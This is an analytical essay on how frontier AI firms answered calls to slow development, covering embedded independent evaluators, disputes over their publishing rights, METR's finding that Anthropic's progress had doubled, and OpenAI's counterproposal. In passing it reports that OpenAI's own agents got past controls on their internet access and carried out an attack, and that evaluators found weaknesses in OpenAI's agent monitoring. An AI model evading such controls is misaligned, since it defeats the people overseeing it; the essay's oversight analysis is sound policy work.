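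Anthropic's only unilateral commitment was to the evaluators, a form of openness. It left slowing down to steps that required other people. Evaluators are a good place to begin because they could provide the visibility that helps firms keep to a safe pace in Fudenberg and Koh's model. They are also an easier place to begin, because a company gives up some privacy and staff time to work with them, while it could lose its lead by slowing down.

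Amodei's pledge resembles the opening move in GRIT, except that he gave no schedule and Anthropic had not yet worked out what evaluators would see or how they would report.

### Who replied, and with what

Most of the industry's leaders agreed with Amodei within hours. Altman wrote that he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this did not commit him to any policy. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

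Altman also matched the openness by promising the same day that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-level access. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed the idea of embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

No other company responded by slowing down, but Anthropic had not yet slowed down either. Later in September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it says had a "real competitive cost". Press reports at the time linked the pause to OpenAI's own agents getting past controls on their internet access, so it was not necessarily a response to a rival.

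The US and Chinese governments, the two that mattered most, were hostile to the proposal. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese response was to call the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, wrote that Amodei wanted to hold back China's AI with technological barriers and keep the country out of global AI governance. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also disagreed with Amodei.

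At the end of September, however, Trump and leading AI executives signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included independent evaluation among its four safety measures. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it did not specify how anyone should carry out the evaluations, according to The Indian Express. The US government had endorsed independent evaluation for the whole industry, but not slowing down, less than three weeks after one company had promised to let evaluators in.

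### What evaluators may see and publish

On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic would pay for the work directly, although it thought governments or a pooled fund should eventually do so.

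On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make evaluators "meaningfully independent". One of their conditions was that an evaluator should have no other significant business with frontier AI companies. Accenture is an awkward choice by that standard because it already had a commercial partnership with Anthropic to help large companies use Claude. METR comes closer, since it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. But critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors.

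Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them editorial independence. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that both companies were privately seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside more than one laboratory at a time.

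Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, and said it normally removes confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it has made major redactions.

By 15 October Anthropic had agreed terms with METR, and six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic was developing three tiers of access.

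| Tier | What evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1, which includes the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio | What they need for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More information | Their findings without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions |
| 3, which includes METR | Roughly what an employee can see | Much the same as tier 2 |

Anthropic can require METR to remove information only if it falls into narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. Customer data, legally privileged material and Anthropic's model architecture are off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. METR's embedded team must keep its work confidential,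 even from METR colleagues working with Anthropic on other projects.

These terms give outsiders some insight into how a company behaves without showing its rivals how to catch up. But six people can check only part of what a frontier developer does. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs counters that large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff. He would treat METR's arrangement as a pilot.

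OpenAI has delivered less than it promised. In October, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, finished a three-week test of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several new weaknesses. The test was useful, but a METR employee had already done the same kind of three-week test on Anthropic's monitoring by March, half a year before either company promised embedded evaluators.

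OpenAI had also invited METR and Redwood to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The two groups planned to spend two days at the company but needed six, spread over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. They praised the access they eventually got. They also admitted that when they drafted, edited and redacted their report, they were influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents. Evaluators who need a company's permission to return may soften their findings even if the company never asks them to.

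The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the commitment excellent but thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully provided employee-like access. He attributes this more to the desire to protect intellectual property, which even a well-meaning company has, than to bad faith.

### Twice as fast

On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR studied the company from 12 August to 29 October, using internal data and interviews with staff. The study began before Amodei's pledge and was separate from the embedded team's work.

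METR based its estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up partly on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Allowing for other uncertainties, METR put the true figure between 1.3 and 3. Scores from unreleased models raised the estimate, and an earlier Anthropic document that left out the newest of these models had put the speed-up at 1.7.

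METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in research, mostly to assist people rather than replace them. Anthropic's employees guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because the employees had given them little thought and because one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company as much.

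The estimate could be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and because progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could be too low if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that view and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study.

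The report shows that Anthropic's early commitments had not kept the company to its earlier pace. At the end of October, Anthropic would have had to halve its speed to return to its 2025 pace. Some headlines treated the report as proof that Anthropic had ignored its own call to slow down. That is only partly fair, because Anthropic had promised to admit evaluators, not to slow down alone, and most of the acceleration came before 12 September.

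The public cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap for others to go faster".

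Anthropic would make the race worse by publishing methods for faster research, the kind of openness Bostrom warned about. But a company can use the same argument to hide the facts that outsiders most need to judge the danger. The arrangement depends on trusting METR, which showed some independence by saying publicly that Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", a criticism unlikely to be welcome to a company about to sell shares.

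The finding also bears on Anthropic's scaling policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

### What Anthropic did alone in November

Amodei (2026) proposed a law in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. The law would include risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and limits on how far capabilities can get ahead of safety. Anthropic also took several steps without waiting for a law. Parekh (2026), a technology newsletter writer, lists them all.

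| What Anthropic is doing | What it gives up | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable | A little research speed | Evaluators inside the company |
| Delaying the pretraining of its next model (the first and largest stage of training) from November to January or later | Up to six weeks of its lead, or more if the delay grows | Evaluators, and perhaps rivals that notice a late release |
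| Pausing the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse | Sales | Anyone |
| Moving dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security, with over 100 more to follow | The work of some of its most senior researchers | Evaluators, and rivals that hear about it from staff |
| Restricting the computers that hold its most sensitive models, and fixing more than 18,000 security flaws | Staff and computing time | Evaluators |

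These are the first steps in Anthropic's attempt to slow itself. Amodei described them as experiments, not permanent commitments. He also said no safety incident had prompted the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

The delay and the staff moves are the more convincing evidence of restraint, because they would hurt a company that cared only about winning more than one that also wanted time for safety work. Amodei notes that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up half its lead. The real loss is probably smaller, since the company can keep improving the models it has already trained. The security work is weaker evidence, because a company racing at full speed would also want to stop thieves from stealing its models.

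Pausing releases is the easiest step to verify, but it does not stop Anthropic from building stronger models and using them internally. It may even make the race harder to follow, because rivals learn a lot about a company from the models it sells.

The 14-day wait is the smallest step, and the mathematician Olle Häggström finds it almost laughably short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that control is lost after six more generations of models and that all progress stops during each wait, which would give humanity 84 more days.

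Even this overstates the delay, because Anthropic's researchers can use the previous model while they wait. If the new model would have made them 20% faster, each 14-day wait delays their work by a little over two days, or about two weeks over six generations. The wait would slow research much more if new models did most of it themselves.

Amodei would like the law to set an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, much longer than the 14 days Anthropic will wait when its competitors don't have to. A security-seeker in an assurance game would behave like this, but so would a company that wanted credit for supporting rules it did not expect to face soon.

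Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should delay doing so whatever its rivals do. He belongs to a camp that wants the leading companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, a proposal known as SURA. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### OpenAI's answer

A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own. They proposed that AI developers agree to limit how far superintelligence can exceed human intelligence, and raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold.

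OpenAI also decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The company calls perplexity its closest equivalent to a model's IQ, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick.

This is a real move towards openness, since the figures are commercially sensitive. But Pachocki had presented the idea on 22 November, so OpenAI did not devise it in reply to Amodei's essay. Pachocki has also admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot reproduce OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

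The leading American companies are nearly level, so publishing capabilities could also make the race worse, as it can in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The figures would be more helpful if they showed whether OpenAI was keeping to an agreed limit. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

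Altman and Brockman also complained that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Anthropic had given a similar reason for dropping its pledge to pause. Each company says it would do more if it could be sure of its rivals. By the end of November each had given up something, but neither had agreed to a limit that the other could check.

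### Why rivals matched some promises and not others

Shared alarm is the simplest explanation for the quick agreement in September. OpenAI's own agents had carried out the Hugging Face attack, and many AI company employees had petitioned for a way to slow down. But both companies had asked for one in June, before the attack, so the summer's incidents cannot be the whole explanation. Alarm explains OpenAI's pause in September well, but not why frightened companies then tried to control what evaluators could publish.

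Some companies may also have expected regulation and wanted to shape it. A developer that already gives evaluators access on terms it has negotiated can offer those terms to legislators as a model. This motive was probably weak on 12 September, when the president opposed any slowdown, but stronger by late November, after Democrats had done well in the midterm elections and both companies had published detailed proposals.

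Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. It had confidentially filed a draft prospectus before the first essay appeared, and Alberto mentions the view that the essay was marketing for the offering. A promise to admit evaluators might reassure investors, but delaying a model and pausing releases seem unlikely to attract them. However, Anthropic announced the delay only after listing in November, and its share price was up about 8% that morning. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors do not seem to have thought the delay ruinous.

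Amodei calls his own explanation a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some applicants praise safety practices because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. The theory predicts that rivals will copy what recruits and journalists can see, and a promise to admit evaluators is much more visible to them than a slower training schedule.

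The four motives are hard to separate, because all of them would lead companies to match a rival's statements first, its openness second and its slowing last. Alarm and reputation seem to me to best explain Altman's same-day promise, since no law or investor required it. None of the four gives a company much reason to match a slowdown it cannot see.

In a race to the top, a company has more influence on others if it is in the lead, but Amodei concedes that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that it could set a good example from second place.

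### Charges of a cartel

A slowdown that leading companies arranged among themselves would look a lot like a cartel. Each company could keep its position and spend less on competing, while newer companies faced rules the leaders had helped to write. Amodei acknowledges that some of the coordination he wants is legally difficult and would need government support.

Sacks had made a related charge a year earlier, in October 2025, when he accused Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replied that in his judgment Clark and Amodei were not faking their concern. That answers the charge of dishonesty, but people can sincerely believe in rules that also help their company, so the charge of self-interest remains unanswered.

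The details of Amodei's proposed law are a better reply to the charge that the companies are acting as a cartel. The law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so it would restrict Anthropic and its largest competitors most. It would also let public agencies or licensed outsiders block a company's training runs as well as its releases, a power that a cartel would be very unlikely to want an outside body to have over its members. OpenAI's proposal is more open to the charge because it relies on agreement among the companies and gives governments no particular role.

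### The lead over China

Amodei objects to stopping mainly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The length of any slowdown therefore depends on the American lead over China, which he estimates is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

Amodei wrote in his first essay that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. If China kept going at full speed, the slowdown he wants would use up the whole lead he thinks the companies have, and probably more. A leader that also wanted to keep four months for final testing could delay by only two to eight months.

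Chinese developers might slow down too if they depend on copying American advances, which would give American companies more room to slow down. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei thinks it is, especially if the question is whether China would push the frontier far beyond where the Americans stopped. If he is right, the companies could restrain themselves much more than they have.

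Amodei instead wants to widen the lead by tightening controls on advanced chip exports to China, while the US government seeks Chinese cooperation on safety. He also praised the two governments' agreement on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Export controls would gain time even if China refused to cooperate. But they also threaten China's ability to keep up, which gives it good reason to work harder on its own chips and models. The Global Times had already described the first essay as a plan to hold the country back.

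The companies have offered China little that might change its mind. METR's staff work inside an American company under confidentiality agreements, so Beijing has to take their word for what they find. The 14-day wait and the delay to the model might reassure a government that believed in them, but Anthropic can end both at any time. Unlike the bargain Stafford and Trager describe, Amodei's plan offers China no technology in return for restraint.
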